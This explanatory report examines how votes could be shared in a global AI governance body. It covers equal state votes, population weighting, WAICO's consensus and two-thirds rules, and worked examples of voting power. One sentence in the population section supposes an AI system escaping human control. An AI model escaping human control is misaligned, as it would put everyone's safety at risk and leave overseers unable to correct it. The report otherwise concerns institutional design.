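# How Votes and Authority Could Be Shared in a Global AI Governance Body: States, Populations and Continents

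## What a global AI body would decide, and how votes can be shared out

A global AI governance body would be an international organisation through which states jointly assess, regulate or share artificial intelligence (AI). No such body with the power to bind states exists yet. Its founders would have to choose how it makes decisions, and its possible members are very unequal. The United Nations (UN) has 193 member states. China and India each have about 1.4 billion people, while Tuvalu has roughly ten thousand, and the United States and China develop the most capable AI models. The founders could give each state one vote, or weight votes by population, money or technical capability. They could also reserve seats for regions, or admit continental organisations such as the African Union and the European Union as members with their own votes.

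### Where things stand in December 2026

The UN has a scientific panel on AI and an annual forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can bind a state. In July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026) describes WAICO as a body for cooperation, not rule-making. On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. China's state news agency Xinhua reported that he wanted states to develop it within a year, under independent oversight (*Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The UN's own news service, in an account carried by allAfrica, quoted a more modest request, that states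 "begin discussions" (*UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue the framework.

The Global Dialogue is the closest thing to a world assembly on AI, but it is weak by design. The UN General Assembly set it up as "a platform to discuss international cooperation" in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It meets for at most two days a year and does not cover military AI. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) call the format "non-negotiating" because governments, companies and scientists exchange views without drafting a treaty.

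Its first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All UN members could attend, and the United Nations, in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, counts delegations from 163 countries. According to Guterres, 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. What the meeting produced was the co-chairs' summary, with four areas of "emerging convergence" that the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

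- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few, if any, governments would reject any of these, and none of these commits a government to anything. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed meeting of policy specialists later that month. Several saw the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape the direction of AI governance, while others found the talk abstract and the way forward unclear. The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs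 have a slightly stronger mandate, to consult governments and agree "common understandings" on priorities. No third meeting has a mandate so far.

### The tasks, and which of them would bind states

Most of what people want from a global AI body falls into five categories, and the reasons voting matters differ for each.

In a scientific assessment, experts review the research and report what it supports, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. Their findings bind nobody. The UN's AI panel already has this job, and the General Assembly requires its reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel's co-chairs went further and, according to Tanner and colleagues, declined to recommend any policy, arguing that recommendations would politicise the evidence. States may still quarrel over who chooses the experts.

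Standards are voluntary unless a treaty or national law makes them compulsory. Camelli and de Mooij propose a common framework for testing frontier models (the most capable ones at any time), with shared risk categories and thresholds above which developers would have to disclose information. They also propose templates that regulators could use to recognise one another's work. A voluntary standard can still be expensive for a country that had no part in writing it. Schoemaker argues that standards carry the assumptions of the people who write them, while the cost of adapting falls on everyone else. A small state therefore has reason to want a vote even on voluntary standards.

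Inspection is different because a state has to let outsiders in, or make its companies do so. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that states should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Any limit on AI development that states expect one another to keep also requires inspection. In September, Guterres had warned that voluntary pauses will not solve the problem if they are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The legal scholar Chesterman goes further in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), arguing that the global deficit in AI governance is the absence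 of red lines, above all for AI that people could neither control nor contain. Limits and inspections would bind states most plainly, including, under some voting rules, states that had voted no.

A global body would also decide how to share computing power and benefits. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips on which developers train and run AI models, with governments, businesses and philanthropies jointly providing access. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI, which Schoemaker puts at three billion dollars. Some scholars look to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states pay for jointly. These proposals would bind states only if contributions were compulsory. Either way, somebody has to decide which countries get the chips, and members will want votes on that.

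Rules on data are the least developed of the five. The questions concern the quality of the data used in AI systems, where the data come from, and whether one country's data work with another's systems. Schoemaker counts three international initiatives that touch on these questions separately, but says no overall assessment exists. Such an assessment would not bind anyone, whereas rules on what developers may train on, or on moving data across borders, would bind states if they were part of a treaty.

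The consultations before the Geneva meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most of the others put safety first. Under either priority, a majority of members would be voting on matters that mainly affect a few, either by deciding how to use resources those few supply or by restraining their development of dangerous AI. The few are largely the same countries in both cases, and they have the most to lose from being outvoted.

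None of this is close to happening. Chesterman calls the international response so far "overwhelmingly non-binding", and says that when states discussed the matter at a 2024 UN summit, there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious institution.

### The parts of a voting system

This example uses a single proposal to limit large training runs. A training run is the long computation in which an AI model learns from data, and larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. Under the proposal, no developer in a member state may start a run above a certain size until international inspectors have approved its safety plan. The body has five invented members, whose opinions stay fixed throughout.

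| Member | Share of population | Share of computing power | Position on the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 70% | against |
| B | 55% | 20% | for |
| C | 15% | 5% | for |
| D | 6% | 3% | for |
| E | 4% | 2% | against |

The lopsided column for computing power is fairly close to the real distribution. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the UN panel's figures, which Tanner and colleagues cite.

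In the simplest arrangement, all five members sit in a single organ, the plenary. Each has one vote, and a proposal needs a simple majority, meaning more than half. The limit passes by three votes to two, and A, which owns most of the machines, has to comply with a rule it opposed.

If the decision rule, the share of votes that a proposal needs, is raised to two-thirds, the limit fails because three votes out of five make only 60%. A and E are then a blocking minority, meaning that together they can stop a proposal but cannot pass one by themselves. If E abstains, the result depends on the charter's wording. If the charter requires two-thirds of the votes cast, the limit has three out of four and passes. If it requires two-thirds of all members, the limit still has three out of five and fails.

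Vote weight is the share of all votes that a member casts, and so far every member has had 20%. If votes are shared out by population instead, the supporters, B, C and D, have 76%, enough even for the two-thirds rule. If votes are shared out by computing power, the same three governments have 28%, and the limit fails under any majority rule. A would then win every vote that needed only a simple majority, even if the other four members opposed it.

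Vote weight is a poor guide to influence. Voting power measures how often a member's vote decides the outcome. In the earlier example of votes by population with a two-thirds rule, treat the percentages as 100 votes. B and A together have 75 and can pass a proposal, as can B and C with 70. B, D and E have only 65 and cannot. The four members other than B have 45, so they cannot pass one without B. For each member, there are sixteen ways the other four could vote for or against a proposal. B's vote decides the result in twelve of the sixteen cases, A's in four and C's in four. D and E have 10 votes between them, but their votes never decide the result. A has a third more votes than C but the same voting power.

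A veto lets one member stop a proposal however the others vote. If A had a veto, the limit would fail under every rule tried so far. A member can also have a veto in effect, even if the charter doesn't call it one. In the population example, nothing can pass without B, because the other four members together fall well short of two-thirds. Anyone checking a proposed voting rule should look for hidden vetoes like this.

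Many international bodies avoid voting and decide by consensus, which means that they adopt a text if no member formally objects. Unanimity is stricter because every member must vote in favour, whereas under consensus an unenthusiastic member can stay silent. A or E could block the limit by objecting, though in practice the members would probably keep negotiating and raise the permitted size of a run until A no longer objected. Consensus tends to produce agreements with less substance. The General Assembly adopted the resolution that set up the Global Dialogue by consensus, which may partly explain why the Dialogue can do so little.

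A large organisation usually leaves much of its business to a council, a smaller organ that makes decisions between meetings of the plenary or in its place. Say the council has three seats, with one vote each and a simple majority. The limit fails by two votes to one if A, B and E hold the seats, but passes unopposed if B, C and D do. If only the council can submit a limit to the plenary for a vote, A and E can block it by holding two of the seats, even though its supporters have a three-to-two majority in the plenary. A state may therefore care more about its chance of a seat than about its vote in the plenary.

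This all assumes that the five have joined. If A stays out, the limit passes more easily, by three votes to one, which clears the two-thirds rule. But it is much less useful, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it, and 70% of the computing power is now beyond its reach. Founders can also make the mistake of admitting too few members. Schoemaker points out that existing AI arrangements outside the UN choose their own members and give outsiders no standing. However, Stix (2021) observed in *Foundations for the Future* that a body that coordinates many members may take longer to reach a common understanding before it can act.

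### Which unit should count equally

One member, one vote, the rule under which the limit passes by three votes to two, treats the five states equally but gives a person in E almost fourteen times as much weight as a person in B. Allocating votes by population removes that inequality, but under a two-thirds rule it leaves D and E with no influence. A government that supplies most of the money or computing power may argue that both methods are unfair to those who contribute most, and that votes should follow contribution. Others start from regions, so that every part of the world has a seat even on a small council. Founders can combine these ideas, for instance by requiring a majority of states and a majority of population at once, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give to equality among states, people, contributors and regions.

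## One state, one vote

Governments know equal voting best from the United Nations General Assembly, where each member has one vote under Article 18 of the UN Charter. Article 2 bases the UN on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", which means that all states have equal legal standing, whatever their size. Tuvalu can refuse to sign a treaty just as China can, and neither has legal authority over the other.

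This does not settle how a new organisation should vote. The same Charter gives five states a veto in the Security Council, and every UN member accepted that by joining. Taken strictly, sovereign equality requires that a state take on new obligations only by consent. Any majority vote that binds the states that lose departs from this principle, whether the votes are equal or weighted. People who want equal votes in an AI body therefore need reasons beyond sovereign equality.

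### The case for equal votes

Governments that accept majority voting all give up the right to refuse, so it seems fair that each should get an equal vote in return. A large state can answer that it gives up this right on behalf of many more people or AI developers. Much of the disagreement over voting rules is about whether members are pooling the authority of governments, which is equal in law, or something they hold in very unequal amounts, such as population or AI industry.

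Equal votes are also simple, because the founders need only a list of members. To weight votes, they need a formula, data that every member trusts and a procedure for updating both. This is awkward even for population, which changes slowly, and a weighting by computing power could be out of date before the treaty came into force.

The more serious argument for one state, one vote is that it protects small states. A state with a large market or a chip industry can influence AI rules without a vote, while a small state mostly has to live with rules that others wrote. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that the "Brussels effect", in which the European Union's rules spread abroad, leads countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America to conform to frameworks that often overlook their priorities. As an example of different priorities, they cite the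 African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which sorts risks by kind: environmental, system-level, structural, and risks to African values. The environmental risks include electronic waste and the threat that data centres pose to water supplies. The EU's AI Act instead ranks AI systems by how serious the risk is, from minimal to unacceptable.

The global influence of the EU's AI rules is less certain. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the international lawyer Jianyun Huang accepts that the EU's data protection law reshaped practice worldwide but finds that the AI Act's hoped-for influence "has yet to materialize". Huang still favours equal votes in the plenary of an AI organisation because they would give Global South states leverage and prevent technologically advanced states from dominating.

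An equal vote is worth less to a government that can't judge what it is voting on. At the Geneva meeting in July, Song Haitao, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that countries of the Global South generally lack capacity in technical assessment, safety audits and standard-setting (王 and 陈, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). A two-person delegation can vote on a testing standard hundreds of pages long, but it will probably rely on someone else's reading of the standard. Training and shared technical staff would therefore matter about as much to such a state as the voting rule.

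### The 118 absent states

Advocates of a more equal system nearly always cite one number, 118. It comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert group that Guterres set up. The group picked seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN and counted which of the 193 UN members had endorsed or taken part in each:

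- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies (2019)
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by ministers of the G7, seven rich democracies (2023)
- the Bletchley and Seoul declarations from two AI safety summits (2023 and 2024), which count separately

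Seven states were in all of them and 118 were in none. The gap between regions is very wide.

| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

The seven states that took part in all seven initiatives are the members of the G7. One of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so no other state could have taken part in all seven. The figure of 118 absent states does not have this problem, but it depends on what the group left out. The group did not count a recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, or two General Assembly resolutions on AI. If it had, hardly any state would have been absent. It also did not count a country as involved just because it belonged to the EU or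 the African Union. The figure therefore measures absence from arrangements that mostly chose their own members, which is a fair thing to measure but is different from absence from all international discussion of AI.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence adds in a set of slides that nine of the 118 countries are among the top 60 AI nations. A lack of AI activity at home can't explain the absence of at least those nine.

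UN News (2025) repeated the number in September 2025. Two months later, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a mostly Chinese group of experts, repeated it too. Both rely on the 2024 report, whose sample includes no initiative newer than May 2024.

Every UN member can now take part in the Global Dialogue, and WAICO, which any state can apply to join, now has 38 founding members. WAICO has done less than the Dialogue to bring in newcomers. China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, which all signed in July, are G20 members and so were never among the 118.

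The 118 countries that had no part in AI governance in 2024 have somewhere to talk in late 2026, but the Dialogue takes no votes and binds nobody, so few of them have any more control over the rules than they had then. When the report came out, IISD, a research institute, quoted a UN press release warning that AI's effects "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say". This is a good reason to include every state, but a weaker reason to give every state the same vote, because a system of weighted votes could also include all 193 members. At WAICO's launch Guterres said that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), but seats can carry very different numbers of votes. The World Internet Conference's experts are similarly vague. They want countries to "participate equally"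 in setting agendas and negotiating rules, and propose open and traceable procedures, but their discussion of representation doesn't cover how anyone would vote.

If the 118 states had equal votes and voted together, they would have 61% of the total. They could pass anything that needed a simple majority but would be eleven states short of two-thirds.

### WAICO's voting rules

WAICO is the first intergovernmental organisation specifically for AI, and its founders have already had to choose a voting rule. Much of the early commentary is of little use for understanding that rule. In a draft of June 2026, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues compared fifteen AI governance initiatives, giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO scored one out of five. On 18 July, two days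 after the signing, Hárs (2026), in *WAICO emerges*, still described the founding agreement as not publicly available. The fullest account of what states signed is an August 2026 blog post by the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras, who cites the agreement article by article.

WAICO has two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Every member state sits on the Council, and there is no smaller executive council. The Council decides at plenary sessions, where two-thirds of all member states must be present for a decision to be valid. The members elect a chairperson at their annual session, "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution".

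Under Article 7, the Council decides by consensus. If members can't reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. Magliveras mentions no weighting or veto, so each member has one vote.

If all 29 original signatories were members, 14 votes could carry a decision, since the quorum would be 20 and two-thirds of 20 is slightly more than 13. Magliveras puts the number at 13. With 38 members, the quorum is 26 and 18 votes would be enough, which is less than half of the membership. If all 38 voted, a decision would need 26 votes.

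The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that with three members, two would make a quorum and a single vote in favour could decide. Decisions need two-thirds of the votes, so that could happen only if the other member present abstained. Still, the Council writes its own rules of procedure and financial regulations and approves applications for membership, so two or three governments that ratified early could make many of these decisions before others joined.

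Membership in WAICO is open to all states, with no stated criteria beyond the Council's approval. UN bodies are also open to all states, but Guey and colleagues thought the proposal was distinctive in combining open membership with an agenda centred on development. Several of the Western-led initiatives in their comparison admit states that share certain values, such as human rights and democracy. WAICO has no such test, though the approval step gives members some control. If all 38 members were present for a vote on a disputed application, 13 could keep the state out.

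Other organisations can take part but not vote. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from a European office that follows Chinese standard-setting, the Council may grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations. The African Union could therefore become an observer but not a member, since only states can join.

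WAICO's members pay annual contributions, but those that pay more get no extra votes. The scale is based on the ten contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which has a further class for the least developed countries. The Council can also consider a country's level of development and capacity to pay. WAICO may take money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. It may also earn revenue from projects.

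In 2025, before a text was available, there was talk of giving companies voting rights in WAICO. The articles that Magliveras sets out give them none. Companies can donate, but the member states decide whether to accept. Huang goes a little further and proposes that such an organisation have an advisory council on which technology developers, affected communities and governments have an equal voice, though the developers would still only advise.

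### Who has joined, and how much this proves

Representatives of 29 states signed the agreement on 16 July, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC lists 37 members: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. On 9 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that there were 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify, as 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. The agreement then needed two more ratifications to take effect, so "founding member" still meant a state that had signed.

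SESEC's list does not include the United States, any EU member, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia or India. Hárs attributes the American absence to opposition to regulating AI, and the European absence to the AI Act, which takes a very different approach. For India, Hárs points to Pakistan's membership and to India's interest in following the European model. Many large developing countries are also absent, including Nigeria, Bangladesh, Egypt and Mexico.

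SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 cover nearly half of the world's population, but UN projections for 2025 give a lower figure of about 3.3 billion people, or 40%. More than two-fifths of them live in China.

China proposed the organisation, hosts it and is its only member at the frontier of AI, yet it has accepted one vote out of 38 and no veto. To block a decision at a full meeting, it would need the support of twelve other members. China's membership shows that a frontier state can be willing to join an AI organisation with equal votes.

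But equal voting poses very little risk to China. WAICO's functions, as Magliveras lists them, are to match supply with demand among members, build capacity, coordinate strategies and standards, support open-source development and cooperate with other organisations, all for civilian AI. The list does not include inspecting laboratories or limiting training runs. Magliveras thinks WAICO could in time produce binding principles without a new treaty. An attempt to produce binding principles that China disliked would test equal voting much better than anything so far.

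China also has plenty of influence that doesn't depend on votes. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová suggests that Chinese norms may spread more through infrastructure and AI models than through documents, and that WAICO may give China a "standing constituency for its UN positions". Thirty-eight states have a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly. Equal voting makes small states worth courting, because a poor government costs less to win over than a rich one and its vote counts the same. Hárs believes that Ethiopia and Kenya, which owe China a lot for infrastructure, had little choice but to sign. This may be too strong, since Angola has borrowed more from China than any other African country and isn't on SESEC's list.

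### How small a majority can be

The standard objection to equal votes is that a majority of states can represent a tiny minority of people. A simple majority of the 193 UN members is 97 states. According to the UN's projections for 2025, the 97 least populous members, from Tuvalu up to Israel, have about 283 million people in total, which is 3.4% of humanity and fewer people than live in the United States.

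At the other end, seven states have half of humanity: India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil.

| Group of UN members | Share of votes | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| The 97 smallest (a simple majority) | 50.3% | 3.4% |
| The 129 smallest (a two-thirds majority) | 66.8% | 8.7% |
| The 65 smallest (enough to block two-thirds) | 33.7% | 0.9% |
| The 7 largest | 3.6% | 51% |

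The same thing can happen inside WAICO. The 25 smallest of the 37 members on SESEC's list have 13% of the members' combined population, but they could pass a decision at a full meeting even if China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Russia all voted against it.

No real vote is likely to look like these extreme cases. The 97 smallest states include Norway, Singapore, Libya, Israel, Nicaragua and Tuvalu, which agree on very little. Small states don't have a common interest in AI merely because they are small; Switzerland, for example, has more reason to vote with Germany than with Sierra Leone.

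A more realistic majority is the Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating coalition at the UN. All but one of its 134 members are full UN members, so it could reach two-thirds by itself. It also contains well over half of humanity, even without China. If this coalition voted to limit training runs and the United States voted against, critics could object that the majority had very few of the machines used for training, but not that it represented a small fraction of the world's people. The population objection is therefore correct as arithmetic but probably not the most important one for AI, and weighting votes by population would do little to reassure the states that develop the most capable models.

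Another objection is that each vote belongs to a government, not to the people it governs, and some governments are not accountable to their citizens. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, argues in the CEIAS collection that China uses the language of multilateralism to favour forums where only states count over those that also admit civil society, and that in practice this means deference to state control of information. The Straits Times (2026), in *China calls for more Global South voices to be heard at UN*, reports that in June 2026 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described countries "whether large or small, strong or weak" as equal members of the international community, though China has no plans to give up its veto in the Security Council. Caster's point applies to any rule under which governments cast the votes, including weighted ones, but it weakens the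 claim that equality among states is equality among the people AI affects.

### Do consensus, supermajorities and recommendations answer the objection?

Defenders of equal votes usually reply that the arithmetic rarely matters, because international bodies avoid voting. The General Assembly adopts most of its resolutions without a vote, and WAICO's members have to try for consensus first. The strength of this reply depends on what happens when consensus fails. In WAICO a vote can follow, which gives a member that holds out a reason to settle but also means that small states could still use their majority. If no vote can follow, any member can block a decision, and equal votes give the majority no advantage.

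The UN climate conferences decide by consensus, since the parties have never agreed on a voting rule. The Voice St. Lucia's *Why Consensus Does Not Always Serve Small Countries* (2026), a Caribbean commentary on those conferences, treats the problem as one of survival and asks what small states can do when the system they trusted cannot deliver what they need. Consensus gives a small island the same formal protection as a large emitter, but the island wants action, which a right to block does not help it get. The comparison with AI holds fairly well for safety limits, where a few countries create most of the risk and everyone is exposed to it. It holds less well for sharing computing power, because small states need those same countries to agree to give something away.

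Requiring a supermajority protects large states less than it seems to. Raising the threshold from a simple majority to two-thirds increases the smallest possible share of humanity behind a decision from 3.4% to 8.7%. Any 65 states voting together could then block a decision, whatever their size. India and China together have 35% of the world's people and would still need 63 allies to do so. The United States and China would also need 63 if they ever agreed to resist a limit on frontier models. Either could probably find enough allies on many issues, because many governments depend on one or the other for trade, security or technology. In that case, alliances protect the large state, and the two-thirds rule only reduces the number of allies it needs.

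The third reply is the best one. Most General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so if a majority with 3.4% of the world's people passed one, nobody would have to obey it. The main exception is the UN budget, which the Assembly approves and members have to pay for. On peace and security, where UN decisions bind every member, the founders gave the power to the Security Council and dropped equal voting. For AI, the UN's practice therefore supports equal votes where being outvoted does a state little harm, such as approving the work programme of a scientific panel, adopting voluntary standards or spending donated money. It offers much less support for equal votes on compulsory limits or inspections.

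Equal votes become easier to accept if states may deviate from binding rules as long as they disclose it. Huang describes how the International Civil Aviation Organization achieved near-universal adoption of its standards this way. A state that deviates from a standard has to notify the organisation of the difference, and because other states can see it, they put pressure on that state to comply. An AI body could do the same with testing methods or incident reports, which would give a large state that lost a vote a way out. The approach would fail for a limit on training runs, because the states with the most reason to opt out are the few that could train a model above the limit. A developer can also finish a training run without anyone else's permission, whereas an airline needs other countries to let its aircraft land.

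## Votes in proportion to population

Equal votes for states give a person in Tuvalu about 150,000 times as much weight as a person in India. Supporters of votes in proportion to population object that people, not states, lose jobs to AI, take medical advice from it and would die in a disaster it caused, so each person should count equally. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2012), in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, link this idea to anonymity, the democratic requirement that a decision depend on how many votes each option gets, not on who casts them. They also cite a 1964 judgment in which the US Supreme Court called for each citizen to have an "equally effective voice" in elections.

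The argument for votes in proportion to population fits some AI decisions better than others. If an AI system escaped human control, a Tuvaluan would have as much to lose as an Indian, so the argument supports giving India more votes because it has far more people. But a standard for testing medical software matters more to people whose hospitals use it, and votes based on population don't reflect that difference.

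The complaint about equal votes is at least as old as the UN. *Weighting of Votes in an International Assembly*, written when the United States had 131 million people and Luxembourg 300,000, points out that each could send four delegates to the conferences of the International Labour Organization. Where an assembly required unanimity, Luxembourg could also block a decision that every other member supported.

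### Ways of counting people

The simplest reform keeps governments as the voters and gives each one votes in proportion to its population. On the UN's projections for 2025, India would have 17.8% of the votes, China 17.2% and the United States 4.2%. The European Union already uses population in part, by requiring some decisions to meet a population threshold. Each government would cast all its votes together, however divided its people are. *Voting Structures and the Square Root Law* (2009) describes how the British Labour Party's conference gave trade unions votes in proportion to their membership. Each union also cast its votes together, so a union with a million members counted as a million people who agreed.

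A parliamentary assembly would let a country's representatives disagree with one another. The Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly, which wants such a body alongside the General Assembly, suggests 700 to 900 members, which it estimates is the largest size that can still work efficiently. If 800 seats were allocated strictly by population, each would represent about 10 million people, more than the entire population of roughly a hundred states. The campaign rejects strict proportionality because it calculates that the 128 least populous states would together hold only about 8% of the seats.

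It prefers "degressive proportionality", under which larger countries get more seats but fewer per person. *How many seats would go to country X, Y, Z?*, from the Campaign for UN Parliamentary Assembly, describes models in which China would have between 3% and 10% of the seats and India between 2.8% and 9%. The range is wide because the principle only requires seats to rise more slowly than population, and founders would still have to choose how much more slowly. Delegates would vote individually, not as national blocs. The Campaign's *A democratic world parliament is possible, study concludes* (2009) summarises a 2009 study by the campaigner Andreas Bummel that compared four ways of distributing the seats. Schwartzberg's *Creating a World Parliamentary Assembly* (2012) also sets out four, as steps towards an assembly that the world's people would elect directly.

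Most of these proposals would keep the assembly in which states are equal and add another. In 2000 the Czech president Václav Havel told a UN summit that the UN would probably have to rest on "two pillars", an assembly of governments and a directly elected one, which would make global laws together. The Campaign for UN Parliamentary Assembly's *How democratic is the General Assembly of the United Nations?* quotes the speech. *World Parliamentary Assembly*, by the legal scholars Falk and Strauss, more modestly proposes an advisory "second chamber" to the General Assembly in the meantime.

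Parliamentarians already discuss AI internationally, but they don't decide anything. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, brought what IPU (2026) calls "a parliamentary perspective" to the Global Dialogue in July. In June the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) adopted *Resolution 2662 (2026)*, which warns that efforts to keep AI safe and under democratic rules are falling behind innovation. PACE's resolutions don't bind governments. The assembly is a working example of degressive seats, which members of national parliaments fill. Germany has 18 and San Marino has two, although San Marino's population is about 2,500 times smaller.

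In *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI*, the campaigner Guerreschi proposes that states call a constituent assembly for AI, modelled on the American convention of 1787. Five to seven varied states would start the process and attract dozens more. The article gives no formula for weighting votes by population, and the 1787 convention is an awkward precedent for one because each state delegation had a single vote. Population counted only in the constitution the delegates wrote, which based seats in the House of Representatives on it. As Guerreschi acknowledges, only about one adult in eight had the right to vote at the time.

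In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose ordinary people by lot instead of relying on governments or elections, give them time with experts and one another, and ask for recommendations. Fortune (2023) published a proposal for a global assembly to agree on the boundaries of AI and write a universal bill of rights to guide its development, while local assemblies worked out policies for their own countries. Its precedent was the Conference on the Future of Europe, which had four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists other designs. For example, regional panels could comment on scientific reports before a summit, or partners in many countries could hold local dialogues on a shared plan and combine the results.

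Some of this has happened, though not yet for AI on a global scale. Tech Policy Press' *Could a global citizens assembly rebalance the nationalist AI arms race* reports that a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly launched in New York in September 2024, with backers including Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu. In January 2026 it brought together 105 people to discuss food and climate change, according to *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026). A much smaller exercise on AI took place in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, where 40 citizens produced 20 proposals, according to its final report, the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

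Global Assemblies' *The Civic Assembly* describes the global assembly as a "mini version of the world's population". A lottery gives every person the same chance of selection, but it leaves countries with very unequal representation. In a pure lottery for 105 places, about 19 would go to India and 18 to China, only nineteen countries could expect even one, and Tuvalu would get a place about once in 8,000 assemblies. A sample of 105 is also so small that, if the world were evenly split on a limit to training runs, the assembly could easily split 60 to 40 either way. These faults are tolerable in an advisory body but serious in one whose votes bind states.

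### Why vote weight is not voting power

If founders settled for the simplest version, governments would cast votes in proportion to population. A government's voting power could then differ widely from its vote weight, as with the invented members A to E.

In another example, five members have 40, 40, 10, 7 and 3 votes, and a proposal needs a quota of 51 votes to pass. A swing for a member is a coalition that loses without that member and wins with it. The more swings a member has, the greater its voting power.

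The member with 10 votes has a swing when the others in favour have between 41 and 50 votes. This happens when one large member is in favour along with the member with 7 votes, the member with 3, or both. That makes three coalitions with each large member, or six swings. The member with 7 votes has a swing when the others in favour have between 44 and 50 votes. This happens only when they are one large member and the member with 10 votes, so with two large members it has two swings. The member with 3 votes also has two swings, in the same situations, so its vote counts as much as that of a member more than twice its size.

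Each large member has eight swings. Five involve the other large member, either alone, with one of the smaller members, or with both the 7 and the 3. The other three involve the 10 together with the 7, the 3 or both. The five members have 26 swings in total.

| Votes and population share | Swings, votes by population | Share of swings | Swings, square-root votes | Share of swings | Share of swings, equal votes |
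|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 31% | 8 | 29% | 20% |
| 40 | 8 | 31% | 8 | 29% | 20% |
| 10 | 6 | 23% | 4 | 14% | 20% |
| 7 | 2 | 8% | 4 | 14% | 20% |
| 3 | 2 | 8% | 4 | 14% | 20% |

In the square-root columns, each member's votes are proportional to the square root of its population, so a member with four times the population of another has twice the votes. The quota in these columns is a simple majority.

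Under votes by population, the member with 10 votes has a quarter as many votes as a large member but three-quarters as many swings, because the two large members often need a third party when they disagree. But if the quota rises from 51 to 67, the two large members can pass anything together and each can veto any proposal. The other three members, with a fifth of the population, then have no swings.

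In 1958 the six founders of what became the European Union gave France, Germany and Italy four votes each in their Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A decision needed twelve votes to pass. The other five countries all had even numbers of votes, so together they could never be exactly one vote short. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, note that Luxembourg's vote therefore could not affect any outcome, which remained the case until 1972.

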